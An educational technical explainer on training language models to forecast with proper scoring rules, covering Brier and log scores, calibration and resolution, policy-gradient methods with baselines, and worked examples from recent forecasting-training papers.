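# Training Language Models to Forecast with Proper Scoring Rules

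## What is a proper scoring rule, and what is a forecasting model meant to learn?

A scoring rule is a formula that grades a probability forecast against the outcome. The rule is *proper* if forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they actually believe. Meteorologists were among the first to use scoring rules, to check rain forecasts, and statisticians later adopted them for judging and fitting probabilistic predictions in general. Researchers now use proper scoring rules to train large language models to forecast. The model writes its reasoning and a probability, the rule converts that probability and the outcome into a reward, and training makes highly rewarded answers more likely.

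### The task and its target

Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, train a model on about seven thousand yes-or-no questions drawn from news events. One question asks whether the Trump administration will officially announce a suspension or termination of the 50% tariffs on imports from India before 1 March 2026. The model receives news articles published up to the forecast cutoff, 15 January, writes out its reasoning and finishes with a number between 0 and 1. A parser, a small piece of code, extracts this number, which is called the report, p. The outcome, y, is 1 if the announcement came before the deadline and 0 if it did not. A separate resolver determines y from articles published after the cutoff, without seeing the forecast. Training takes place after the outcomes are known, so the researchers withhold these later articles from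 the model. The reward depends only on p and y, not on the quality of the reasoning.

The realistic target for the model's 15 January forecast is q, the probability of a yes given the information available at the cutoff. The outcome itself would be the perfect answer, but the January articles don't contain it. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, states the same goal formally: the forecaster should give the probability of an event that resolves after the decision time, conditional on an information set that closes before that time.

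So q depends on both the event and the evidence. A trade official with access to the negotiations would have a different q for the same tariffs, and both values could be right. A single outcome also doesn't refute a forecast. If q was 0.7 and no announcement came, 0.7 was still the correct report.

The definition also explains why forecasting researchers worry so much about leaks. Xu and colleagues count a forecast as admissible only if it rests on the permitted information. They describe two ways a leak can occur: the supplied evidence can contain something from after the cutoff, or the model can have seen the outcome during pre-training. Either leak changes the q that the model is meant to learn. If the leaked information includes the answer, q is 0 or 1, and a high score measures recall.

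### Properness

*Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) starts from a practical complaint at the US Weather Bureau that forecasters graded by a formula were tempted to focus on the formula instead of the weather, and to forecast something other than what they expected. Brier called this "hedging" or "playing the system". The same concern applies to language models, because reinforcement learning trains them to produce whatever output gets the highest reward.

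The remedy is to choose a formula for which honesty pays best. Let S(p, y) be the reward for report p when the outcome is y. If the event has probability q, the expected reward is

q · S(p, 1) + (1 − q) · S(p, 0).

*Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines a scoring rule as proper if, for every q, no report has a higher expected reward than p = q. The rule is strictly proper if every other report has a lower expected reward.

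Most work on language models uses one of two strictly proper rules, the Brier score or the log score. For a yes-or-no question, the Brier score is the squared error (p − y)², where p is the forecast probability of yes and y is 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if it is no. Lower is better, so training uses its negative as the reward. (Brier's original version added the squared errors for yes and no, so its scores are twice as large.) The log score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, which is log p for a yes and log(1 − p) for a no. Higher is better, and the best possible value is 0.

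For the Brier score, strict properness takes two lines of algebra. With probability q the event happens and the loss is (1 − p)²; with probability 1 − q it does not and the loss is p². The expected loss is therefore

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q − 2pq + p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

The first term, q(1 − q), does not depend on p. It comes from uncertainty about the outcome, so no forecaster with the same information can avoid it. The second term is the squared distance between the report and the target, and it is zero only when p = q. For the log score, setting the derivative of the expected reward to zero gives q/p = (1 − q)/(1 − p), whose only solution is again p = q.

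Suppose the January articles support a probability of 0.7 for the tariff announcement (an invented figure). For five possible reports, the table gives the expected value of the Brier score, the log score, and two other rewards that might look reasonable. "Accuracy" is 1 when the report falls on the right side of 0.5, and 0.5 when the report is exactly 0.5. "Linear" is the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. The log score uses natural logarithms.

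| Report p | Brier loss (lower is better) | Log score (higher is better) | Accuracy (higher is better) | Linear (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.250 | −0.693 | 0.50 | 0.500 |
| 0.51 | 0.246 | −0.685 | 0.70 | 0.504 |
| 0.70 | 0.210 | −0.611 | 0.70 | 0.580 |
| 0.90 | 0.250 | −0.765 | 0.70 | 0.660 |
| 0.99 | 0.294 | −1.389 | 0.70 | 0.696 |

If the target probability is 0.7, forecasts of 0.5 and 0.9 do equally well under the Brier score because both are 0.2 away from it. The log score is also best at 0.7, but it is clearly worse at 0.9 than at 0.5.

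If an event has a 0.7 probability of happening, any forecast from 0.51 to 0.99 has an expected accuracy of 0.70. An importer deciding whether to hold back a shipment would act very differently on 0.51 than on 0.99, yet training on accuracy doesn't favor either forecast over the other, or 0.7 over both. In Gneiting and Raftery's terms, this reward is proper but not strictly proper, because reporting the true probability maximizes the expected score but so do many other forecasts. Early work on language-model forecasting nevertheless used accuracy for evaluation. *AutoCast++* (2023), for example, used it for true-or-false questions. Accuracy is a fair measure of which system picks the right side more often, but it doesn't distinguish hesitant forecasts from confident ones.

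The linear reward, which equals the probability a forecaster placed on the outcome that occurred, is worse because it encourages exaggeration. If a forecaster believes an event has a probability of 0.7, their expected reward keeps rising as their report moves towards 1, so their best policy is to claim certainty.

These differences can be seen in the graph of G(q), the expected reward of an honest forecaster when the target is q, for q from 0 to 1. Gneiting and Raftery show that, technical conditions aside, a rule is strictly proper exactly when this curve is strictly convex (it bends upwards everywhere) and each report p earns, in expectation, the height at q of the line that touches the curve at p. A strictly convex curve lies above each of its tangents except at the point of contact, so any dishonest report earns less in expectation than an honest one. For the Brier reward, the curve is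 the parabola −q(1 − q), and the gap between curve and tangent is (p − q)². For accuracy, the curve is a V with its corner at 0.5. All reports above 0.5 share one tangent, the line along the right arm, so they all earn the same.

Conversely, any bounded, strictly convex curve yields a strictly proper rule, so there are infinitely many such rules. Under all of them, a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability it believes.

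### Calibration, and why it is too weak a goal

Because nobody observes q and each question has only one outcome, an evaluator can check probabilities only over many questions. The usual check is calibration, which meteorologists call reliability. A forecaster is calibrated if the event happens on 40% of the questions where the forecaster reported 0.4, and likewise for every other value.

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far forecasts are from this ideal. Turtel and colleagues sort the forecasts into ten bins by probability. For each bin, they calculate the absolute difference between the average forecast and the share of questions that resolved yes. They then average these differences, weighting each bin by its number of forecasts. Zero is the best value. The measure is a little crude because forecasts that are too high and forecasts that are too low cancel out in the same bin.

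Its more serious limitation is that a forecaster can reach zero while knowing nothing about any particular question. If 30 of 100 questions resolve yes, a forecaster who reports 0.3 every time is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help distinguish the questions that resolve yes from those that resolve no.

A decomposition that Allan Murphy published in 1973 makes the missing ingredient visible. Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, restates it as

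average Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

To compute these terms, an evaluator groups the forecasts by reported value. Reliability is the average squared gap between each reported value and the frequency of the event in its group, so despite its name, a large reliability term means poor calibration. Resolution is the average squared gap between those group frequencies and the overall base rate, so it measures how well the forecaster separates likely events from unlikely ones. Uncertainty is the base rate times one minus the base rate, which depends only on the questions. The decomposition is exact when the forecasts take a limited set of distinct values, but Siegert notes that binning continuous forecasts usually leaves a remainder.

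In the example, the uncertainty term is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The constant report of 0.3 has zero reliability and zero resolution, so its Brier score is also 0.21. A better-informed forecaster might report 0.1 on 60 of the questions, of which 6 resolve yes, and 0.6 on the other 40, of which 24 do. This forecaster is also perfectly calibrated, but resolution rises to 0.06, so the Brier score falls to 0.15. If the same forecaster overconfidently reports 0.9 instead of 0.6, resolution stays at 0.06 but the reliability term rises to 0.036. The Brier score is then 0.186, which is still better than the constant report's score, even though ECE has risen from zero to 0.12.

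The same reversal occurs in real data. In Turtel and colleagues' dataset, 27.0% of the training questions and 28.5% of the held-out questions resolved yes. From these rates, we can calculate that a program that answered 0.27 to every held-out question would have an ECE of 0.015 and a Brier score of about 0.204. GPT-OSS-120B, the OpenAI model they start from, has an ECE of 0.110 and a Brier score of 0.186 before any forecasting training. The program has a much lower calibration error, but the model has the better Brier score and would be more useful to someone who needed a forecast on a particular question, such as one about Indian tariffs.

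Poor reliability is easier to repair than poor resolution. Zhu and Ebert, writing about weather forecasts, point out that a statistical correction can in principle always restore reliability after the fact, but cannot improve resolution. If events happen 60% of the time when a model writes 0.9, a user can read 0.9 as 0.6. But if a model writes 0.3 for every event, no correction can show the user which events are more likely.

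*Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (Bröcker, 2008) shows that a forecast is calibrated exactly when it equals the probability of the outcome conditional on *some* information. The base rate is calibrated because it is the probability conditional on no information. The target q is conditional on everything the forecaster was given, which is a much stronger requirement, and a strictly proper score distinguishes the two. Suppose that in the 100-question example the evidence supports 0.1 on 60 questions and 0.6 on 40. By the identity derived above, reporting 0.3 throughout adds (0.3 − q)² to the expected penalty on each question, or 0.06 on average. This is the resolution that the constant forecaster gave up. The paper proves that the same kind of decomposition holds for every strictly proper rule, and that a better-informed forecaster never has lower resolution.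 Training a model on such a score therefore rewards both calibration and good use of the evidence, so a separate bonus for calibration is not needed to define the goal.

### From weather forecasts to language models

Brier's paper appeared in 1950, and I. J. Good proposed the log score two years later. In 1971 Leonard Savage used proper scores as a foundation for subjective probability, treating a person's probability as the number they would report under such a score. Gneiting and Raftery published the journal version of their synthesis in 2007, and it remains the standard reference. Researchers turned to language models late, and at first used supervised learning. In *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks*, Zou, Xiao and colleagues (2022) combined thousands of forecasting tournament questions with a news archive ordered by date, and found that the models performed far worse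 than human experts. In *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, Halawi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) combined news retrieval with a model fine-tuned on selected examples of reasoning, and came close to the accuracy of the aggregate forecast of competitive human forecasters.

Every language model is in one sense already trained on a proper scoring rule, because the ordinary training loss for text is the log score, as Shao, Meng and colleagues (2024) explain in *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*. But this loss scores the probabilities that the model assigns to the next token, so a model can predict text very well even if the "0.7" it writes at the end of an argument is a poor forecast. Scoring the forecast that the text conveys takes a different kind of training, because no derivative passes through the step that turns sampled text into a forecast. Band,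 Li and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt with reinforcement learning in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*. They had Llama 2 7B write paragraphs containing statements of confidence, had a reader turn each paragraph into a probability forecast for a related question, and used the log score of that forecast as the model's reward.

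## How can a model learn from a probability that a parser reads out of its text?

Neural networks usually learn by backpropagation. The training software works backwards from the loss through every operation that produced it, computes how the loss would change if each parameter changed slightly, and adjusts the parameters to lower the loss. This is enough only when the loss is a deterministic, differentiable function of the parameters, as Schulman, Heess and colleagues (2015) point out in *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs*. The score of a forecast written as text isn't such a function, so backpropagation alone can't train the model on it.

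The Brier reward −(p − y)² is differentiable with respect to the reported probability p, and its derivative is 2(y − p). If a model reports 0.7 and the tariff announcement comes, the derivative is +0.6, so a slightly higher report would have earned slightly more. But two operations between the parameters and the report make it hard to pass this information back to the parameters.

Sampling and parsing both make the reported probability change in jumps. At each step the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a random draw selects one. A small change to the parameters might raise the chance of an "8" after "0." from 20% to 21%, but the draw still produces a "7" or an "8" and nothing in between. As its parser, *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) uses a regular expression, a search pattern for text,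 to find a number between 0 and 1 in the model's answer. Changing "0.7" to "0.8" moves the report by 0.1, changing it to "0.07" moves it by 0.63, and deleting the number leaves no report.

If we held the random draws fixed and varied one parameter gradually, the reported probability would stay constant over a range of values and then jump. Its derivative is zero almost everywhere, so we can't use it to decide which way to update the parameter.

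### The policy gradient

Although the report jumps, the probability of writing any given text changes smoothly with the parameters. Policy-gradient methods differentiate that probability instead. Let π(o) be the probability that the policy writes rollout o, and R(o) the reward for it. The expected reward is a sum over all possible texts:

J = Σ π(o) R(o).

The parameters affect only π(o), because a given text and a given outcome always earn the same reward. Writing ∇ for the vector of derivatives with respect to the parameters, we get

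∇J = Σ R(o) ∇π(o).

Nobody can compute a sum over all possible texts, but an average over sampled texts can estimate it if each term carries the factor π(o). The derivative of a logarithm supplies this factor. Since ∇log π(o) = ∇π(o) / π(o), we can replace ∇π(o) with π(o) ∇log π(o):

∇J = Σ π(o) R(o) ∇log π(o) = E[R(o) ∇log π(o)].

The trainer therefore samples some rollouts, computes the reward of each, multiplies it by the gradient of that rollout's log probability, and averages the results. The average is an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the expected reward. The reward enters only as a number, so the software has to run the parser and the scoring rule but not differentiate them. Schulman, Heess and colleagues note that the identity holds even if the reward is discontinuous and the sampled variable is discrete, as is the case here. Statisticians call ∇log π the "score function",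 a term unrelated to scoring rules. In reinforcement learning, the estimator is called REINFORCE, a name from work Williams published in 1992.

The log probability of a rollout is easy to differentiate. Because the model writes one token at a time, it is the sum of the tokens' log probabilities, which ordinary language-model training already differentiates. The same reward multiplies every token's term in this sum, including those for the reasoning, so arguments that tend to end in well-rewarded reports become more likely. On any single question, a bad argument that ends in a well-rewarded report by luck is reinforced in the same way.

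The outcome y is also random, and the trainer doesn't know its probability q, but each recorded outcome is one draw from the unknown distribution. As long as the forecast doesn't influence the event, the distribution of y doesn't depend on the model's parameters, so the derivation still holds when the expectation is also taken over outcomes. On average, the updates then follow the gradient of the expected score, q · S(p, 1) + (1 − q) · S(p, 0), averaged over the reports the policy makes. Under a strictly proper rule, the expected score is highest at p = q.

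### Baselines

Without a correction, the formula gives very noisy updates. Brier rewards are all zero or negative, so every sampled rollout becomes less likely, bad ones more so than good ones. *Do Your Own Research* (2026), which trains a forecasting agent on questions from the prediction market Polymarket, instead uses the reward 1 − (p − y)², which is never negative. Uncorrected, it would make every sampled rollout more likely. Both rewards give the right update on average, but with only a few samples the update depends heavily on which rollouts were drawn.

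The usual remedy is to subtract a baseline, b, from the reward. The difference, R(o) − b, is the advantage. Subtracting b leaves the expected gradient unchanged because

E[b ∇log π(o)] = b Σ π(o) ∇log π(o) = b Σ ∇π(o) = b ∇(Σ π(o)) = b ∇1 = 0.

The last steps use that the probabilities of all texts add up to 1 whatever the parameters are. The baseline may depend on the question and even on the outcome, but not on the rollout whose reward it adjusts. A natural choice is the policy's average reward on the question, which makes rollouts with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely. The two versions of the Brier reward then give identical advantages, because the constant 1 cancels when the baseline is subtracted.

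To implement this with standard software, a programmer writes a loss whose derivative is the desired estimate. *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths* (2025) gives such a loss for mathematical reasoning, which multiplies each rollout's log probability by its advantage, averages over the batch, and negates the result. The software treats the advantages as constants, so backpropagation runs only through the log probabilities.

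### An example with three reports

Suppose the target probability for the tariff question is 0.7 and the policy writes only 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9, each a third of the time. With the negative Brier score as the reward, the average reward is −0.117 if the announcement comes and −0.517 if it doesn't. Subtracting the matching average from each reward gives the advantages in the table.

| Report | Reward if yes | Reward if no | Advantage if yes | Advantage if no | Expected advantage |
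|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.133 | +0.267 | −0.013 |
| 0.7 | −0.09 | −0.49 | +0.027 | +0.027 | +0.027 |
| 0.9 | −0.01 | −0.81 | +0.107 | −0.293 | −0.013 |

If the announcement comes, 0.9 has the largest advantage, four times that of 0.7, and if it doesn't, 0.5 does, with ten times that of 0.7. Either way, the update on this one question favours a wrong report over the right one, and only the average over outcomes favours 0.7. A report of 0.9 has an advantage of 0.107 with probability 0.7 and −0.293 with probability 0.3, so its expected advantage is slightly negative.

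Sampling more rollouts for the tariff question would not help with this, because they would all be scored against the same outcome. The averaging has to happen across questions with comparable evidence, some of which resolve yes and others no.

If the policy comes to write 0.7 almost every time, its average reward rises to about −0.21 in expectation. The expected advantage of 0.7 then shrinks towards zero, while 0.5 and 0.9 each have an expected advantage of −0.04, so training no longer pushes the policy towards a different probability.

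Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, simulated a larger version of this example. Their toy language model writes a single token, one of 99 reports from 0.01 to 0.99. They trained it on 10,000 artificial questions in 20 categories, each with its own hidden probability of a yes, and used the log score as the reward. The calibration error fell to 0.005 or less with three ways of computing an unbiased or nearly unbiased advantage, so the noisy single outcomes averaged out as the derivation predicts.

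### How the common algorithms compute the advantage

The example assumed a known average reward for the policy. In practice the trainer has to estimate it, and the main algorithms differ mostly in how they do so. In the table, R is the rollout's reward and G is the number of rollouts the trainer samples for each question.

| Algorithm | Advantage | Where the baseline comes from |
|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | R − b | For example, a running average of earlier rewards |
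| RLOO | R − mean of the other G − 1 rewards | The other rollouts on the question |
| ReMax | R − R(greedy) | One extra rollout that takes the likeliest token at every step |
| PPO | R − V(text so far) | A second network that predicts the reward |
| GRPO | (R − group mean) / group standard deviation | All G rollouts on the question |

*Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) describes REINFORCE with a running average of rewards over all of training as the baseline. This baseline is crude for forecasting because questions differ in difficulty. An honest and well-informed forecaster earns an average of −0.25 on a coin flip and close to 0 on a near-certainty, so a single average for all questions can make a good forecast on a hard question look like a bad one.

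REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) avoids this by comparing rollouts on the same question. Suppose the three reports in the example are sampled rollouts and the answer is yes. The report of 0.9 gets a reward of −0.01 and the other two average −0.17, so its advantage is the difference, +0.16. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains that leaving a rollout's own reward out of its baseline makes the baseline independent of the rollout, so the gradient estimate is exactly unbiased.

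GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training on mathematics problems, includes the rollout's own reward in the mean. R minus the group mean equals (G − 1)/G times the RLOO advantage, so with a fixed group size, including that reward changes only the size of the step. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which weights yes and no outcomes unequally and can make forecasts overconfident. *AlphaBet* (2026), which trains a forecasting agent with GRPO, switches this division off in its main runs.

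*ReMax* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2023) needs only one extra rollout. The model answers the question once by always choosing the most probable token, and the reward of that answer is the baseline. If this greedy answer to the tariff question is 0.7, a sampled report of 0.9 has an advantage of +0.08 after a yes and −0.32 after a no, or −0.04 on average. In the forecasting literature, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues use the name "ReMax" for a variant with a learned baseline, although the original method was designed to avoid learning one.

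Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) learns its baseline by training a value model, a second network that predicts the final reward from the text written so far. The baseline can therefore change from one token to the next. Li and colleagues estimate that the value model and its training use 46% of GPU memory when the model has seven billion parameters.

The main innovation of PPO lies elsewhere. Sampling rollouts is slow, so it is tempting to make several updates from the same batch, but after the first update the batch no longer comes from the current policy, and Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, found that repeated updates often changed the policy destructively. They therefore track the ratio r between a token's current probability and its probability at the time of sampling, and maximise

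min(r · A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A),

where A is the advantage and "clip" keeps r between the two limits. With ε = 0.2, raising the probability of a well-rewarded token by more than 20% brings no further benefit. On seven simulated robotics tasks, clipping raised the average normalised score from −0.39 to 0.82. GRPO uses the same clipping. Both methods commonly add a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, usually the model before training.

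Language models may need clipping less than robots do. Ahmadian and colleagues trained models on human preferences and found that clipping affected less than 5% of the loss in a typical batch, and that removing it made no meaningful difference. They argue that updates are less erratic because a pre-trained model already concentrates its probability on a few sensible tokens. However, their rewards came from a learned model of human preferences, which is a much less noisy signal than a single real-world outcome. In Bereket and Leskovec's experiments, which are more relevant to forecasting, clipping caused no systematic error in the reported probabilities.

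### Mantic's training loop

In March 2026, Mantic, a company that builds forecasting systems, described a complete training loop in *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*, a guest post for Thinking Machines. Mantic trained GPT-OSS-120B using Tinker, Thinking Machines' training service.

Mantic used a pipeline of language models to generate about 10,000 training questions of the form "Will [event] occur before [date]?" The questions date from August 2024 to December 2025, after the model's knowledge cutoff, so Mantic knew answers that the model did not.

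Before training, Mantic researched each question once. For a question such as "Will the United States attack Venezuela before 2026?", search agents would look for reports of a military build-up in the Caribbean, statements by President Trump and news about the Venezuelan economy. Mantic summarised the findings in a prompt and used the same prompt for every rollout on that question. Because all rollouts start from the same evidence, differences in reward within a group come from the reasoning and the report, not from luck in searching. However, the model doesn't learn to search, since the research is done before training.

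During training the model reads the stored prompt, reasons, and calls a tool to describe *when* the event might happen. It sets up a mixture distribution, a weighted combination of simpler distributions over dates, and its instructions ask for components that represent different scenarios. The model chooses how many there are, their parameters and their weights. To take invented numbers, it might give a weight of 0.3 to a rapid escalation with a 90% chance of an attack before the deadline, and a weight of 0.7 to a continued stand-off with a 10% chance. The tool adds these up:

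p = 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.34.

The tool calculates the probability p, so the parser doesn't have to search the text for it. The policy gradient is still necessary because the weight on the escalation reaches the tool as sampled text, even though the calculation itself is in principle differentiable (a slightly larger weight gives a slightly larger p). The reward depends only on the probability of an attack before the deadline. Two mixtures that both give 0.34 earn the same reward, even if one puts most of its remaining probability in the following month and the other puts it ten years later.

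Mantic samples eight rollouts per question, scores each with the Brier rule and subtracts the group's mean score, without dividing by the standard deviation. The batch size is 64. If that means 64 questions, each update uses 512 rollouts, and one pass through the data takes about 156 updates.

A group of eight is small; DeepSeekMath used 64 outputs per question. Mantic explains that the group can be small because ties in reward are rare. When a mathematics answer is graded only as right or wrong, all the rollouts in a group can earn the same reward, and then every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. For a given outcome, the Brier reward changes whenever p changes, so two rollouts tie only if they give exactly the same probability.

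Training systems often use one program to generate text quickly and another to compute gradients, and the two can assign slightly different probabilities to the same token even when they run the same model. The samples then come from a slightly different policy than the one being updated, which biases the gradient. Mantic also corrects for this, by adjusting the advantages with importance sampling. In its basic form, this method multiplies each sample's contribution by the ratio of its probability under the policy being trained to its probability under the program that generated it. This gives less weight to texts that the generator produces too often and more to those it produces too rarely.

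Mantic also trained the model without the research and the mixture tool, and the model's score on a forecasting tournament rose by 3 points instead of 7. Because Mantic removed both at once, the comparison doesn't show how much the tool contributed.

Thinking Machines' *Forecasting with RL*, a published training recipe, uses a much simpler loop. It gives the model reference material on a prediction-market question, such as whether Real Madrid will beat Paris Saint-Germain, but no tools, and instructs it to output only a number between 0 and 1. Each update uses 32 forecasts on each of 16 questions, which is again 512 rollouts but over fewer questions. By the reasoning in the three-report example, this gives a better estimate of each question's baseline but a worse average over outcomes.

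### Search calls inside the rollout

A model can learn to search only if searching is part of the rollout. *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a training environment that works this way. Every evening, the environment gives the model about 500 questions that should resolve the next day. The model must search the web at least once before it states a probability, and the environment stores four rollouts per question. The following evening, it looks up the outcomes, fills in the rewards and updates the model with GRPO. It discards questions whose outcomes aren't yet available, which made up 36% of questions in a five-day check.

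A rollout now contains text from two sources. The model writes its reasoning, its search queries and its final report, and the search engine supplies the results. The log probability of the whole sequence splits accordingly:

log P(sequence) = Σ log π(each token the model wrote) + Σ log P(search results, given the query).

The second sum depends on the search engine and the state of the web but not on the model's parameters, so its gradient is zero. The policy gradient therefore involves only the tokens the model wrote. Search queries count as actions, so training makes a query more likely if it tends to lead to good forecasts.

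Search results are part of the same token sequence as the model's own writing, so an ordinary training program would compute a loss for them too. Han and colleagues therefore mask them, which means that the loss skips them, but they stay in the model's context and influence everything it writes afterwards. Without a mask, a good forecast would also make the model more likely to write out the news article it had just read. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) gives the same reason for masking, and identifies the tokens to skip by labelling each message with its author.

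Experiments on question answering suggest that the mask improves results. *ZeroSearch* (2025) trained a three-billion-parameter model both ways, and the average score over seven question sets was 36.1 with the mask and 34.5 without it. Scores rose on five of the sets and did not change on the other two. *Search-R1* (2025) also found that masking made training more stable and improved results. Both papers tested questions with settled answers. The argument from the gradient applies equally to forecasts, but the size of the benefit may differ.

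Searching also gives each rollout in a FutureWorld group its own target probability, because each may find different evidence, whereas all rollouts in a group share one target with Mantic's static prompts. Better information lowers an honest forecaster's expected Brier loss, as in the earlier 100-question example, so a query that returns more useful evidence has a higher expected reward.

A model that searches may also learn to copy someone else's forecast. Prediction markets publish prices that work as probabilities, so a model that looks up the price can do well without much research of its own. *Do Your Own Research* hides its market-price tools during training, but the agent can still search the web up to three times, read pages and examine economic data. Han and colleagues leave prediction-market sites accessible and acknowledge that these sites can give an agent a substantial advantage.

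## Can forecasts be trained without policy gradients?

The policy gradient works for any text and any parser, but its updates are noisy. Of the several methods that avoid it, some backpropagate through a probability, such as the probability of each number the model might write next. Others use the outcomes to choose example texts for supervised training. Only some of these objectives are faithful, meaning that reporting the target probability q is optimal. The faithful ones improve the final step of a forecast but do not teach the model which reasoning to write.

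### Summing over every number the model could write

Suppose a model has written its answer and the word "Confidence:", and the next token will be a whole number from 0 to 100. The software doesn't have to sample that number. It can score all 101 possibilities and weight each score by the probability that the model writes it. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, use this method to train models to state how confident they are in their own answers to factual questions, so y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Let wᵢ be the probability of number i, rescaled so that the probabilities of all the numbers add up to 1, and let N be 100. The loss, which they call the tokenised Brier score, is

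L = Σ wᵢ (y − i/N)².

The weights change smoothly with the parameters, so ordinary backpropagation can minimise L.

The paper's main theorem states that the expected loss is lowest when the model puts all its weight on the number closest to the true probability. The proof needs only the identity for the Brier score from the first section. If the answer is right with probability q, the expected loss is

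Σ wᵢ [q(1 − q) + (i/N − q)²].

This is a weighted average, so it is lowest when all the weight is on the number with the smallest bracket, which is the one closest to q. If q is 0.667, that number is 67. The objective is therefore faithful up to rounding. It separately scores each number the model might write, rather than their average.

For a fixed preceding text, this is the policy-gradient objective computed exactly. With the negative Brier score as the reward, number i earns Rᵢ = −(y − i/N)², and the expected reward is J = Σ wᵢRᵢ = −L. A policy gradient samples a few numbers to estimate the gradient of J, while ConfTuner calculates the whole sum. It even has a built-in baseline. A model computes a raw score, or logit, for each token before converting these scores into probabilities, and the derivative of J with respect to the logit of number i is

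wᵢ (Rᵢ − Σ wⱼRⱼ),

the number's probability times its advantage over the average. The exact sum removes the noise from sampling the report but not the noise from the outcome, so a single yes still favours reports that are too high.

The two methods part ways once the preceding text can vary. Let c be that text, π(c) its probability and J(c) the expected reward after it. By the product rule, the gradient of the overall expected reward is

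∇ Σ π(c) J(c) = Σ π(c) ∇J(c) + Σ J(c) ∇π(c).

ConfTuner uses only the first sum, which improves the report after a given text. The second sum makes a line of reasoning more likely if it tends to lead to good reports. Estimating this sum requires a policy gradient, because it runs over all possible texts. Li and colleagues lose little by leaving out the second sum, because their models write only a sentence or two before the number. A model that weighs ten news articles before it forecasts would lose much more.

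Training with this method took only about four minutes on four GPUs, using 2,000 questions from HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several reasoning steps. The table gives averages over five question sets, four of which were not used in training. AUROC is the chance that a right answer gets a higher confidence than a wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Model | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
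|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.277 | 0.108 | 0.592 | 0.674 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.378 | 0.287 | 0.616 | 0.686 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.439 | 0.188 | 0.522 | 0.681 |

The models became better calibrated and better at distinguishing their right answers from their wrong ones. Accuracy mostly stayed within a few points of the original. The clearest drop was on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, where accuracy fell by three to six percentage points for all three models.

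The model already contained much of the relevant information. Li and colleagues also froze Llama and trained a single output layer to read a confidence from its internal state. When initialized from the model's own weights, this layer reached an average ECE of 0.131 and an AUROC of 0.656, achieving most of the improvement gained by training the model itself.

A weakness of the rescaling is that the loss compares numbers only with each other, so it doesn't train the model to write a number at all. Llama sometimes left out its confidence or repeated itself until Li and colleagues added an ordinary language-modelling loss, which kept it close to its original behaviour.

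### Reading the probability from the answer options

A model can also forecast without writing a number. If it must answer yes or no, its probability for the token "yes" can serve as the report p. Since p is differentiable, the trainer can minimise (p − y)² directly, without sampling or a parser.

Antunes, Schmith and colleagues (2026), in *Narrow Decision Models*, propose a model of this kind for decisions such as which unit of a public legal office should handle a court communication. It generates no text and gives a probability for every option in one pass. They also explain how this direct training relates to a reinforcement-learning scheme that looks quite different. In that scheme, the model samples an option a with probability pₐ and receives the reward cₐ − pₐ, where cₐ is 1 if the option is correct and 0 otherwise. Since pₐ∇log pₐ = ∇pₐ, the expected policy gradient is

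Σ pₐ (cₐ − pₐ) ∇log pₐ = Σ (cₐ − pₐ) ∇pₐ = −½ ∇ Σ (pₐ − cₐ)².

On average, the update follows half the gradient of the negative Brier score, summed over the options. With two options, the errors for yes and no are equal in size, so half the sum is (p − y)². Antunes and colleagues credit this observation to the developer of an open reimplementation of the training method behind Jev, a commercial decision model.

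The derivation works only if the software treats the reward as a fixed number, although the reward contains pₐ. If backpropagation also ran through the reward, training would maximise the expected reward itself, which for a yes-or-no question is

p(q − p) + (1 − p)(p − q).

This is highest at p = q/2 + 1/4. For a target of 0.7, the model would learn to report 0.6, halfway between the target and 0.5.

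If the reward is 1 for a correct option and 0 for a wrong one, training maximises the linear reward from the first section, whose expected value is highest when the model puts all its probability on the most likely option.

Antunes and colleagues recommend sampling only where the trainer learns nothing about the options the model didn't choose. For example, an office that sends a document to the wrong unit finds out that this unit was wrong, but not which one was right. When a forecasting question resolves yes, however, the trainer can score both answers. Training directly, without sampling, then has the same optimum as sampling and less noise.

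The probability a model gives to "yes" is much less informative after the model has reasoned. In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026) sampled 64 rollouts per question from three Qwen3 models, on common-sense questions and on judgements about whether a prompt is safe. In 94.6% to 99.9% of the rollouts, depending on the model and the task, the model gave its final answer token a probability above 0.99, whether or not the answer was right.

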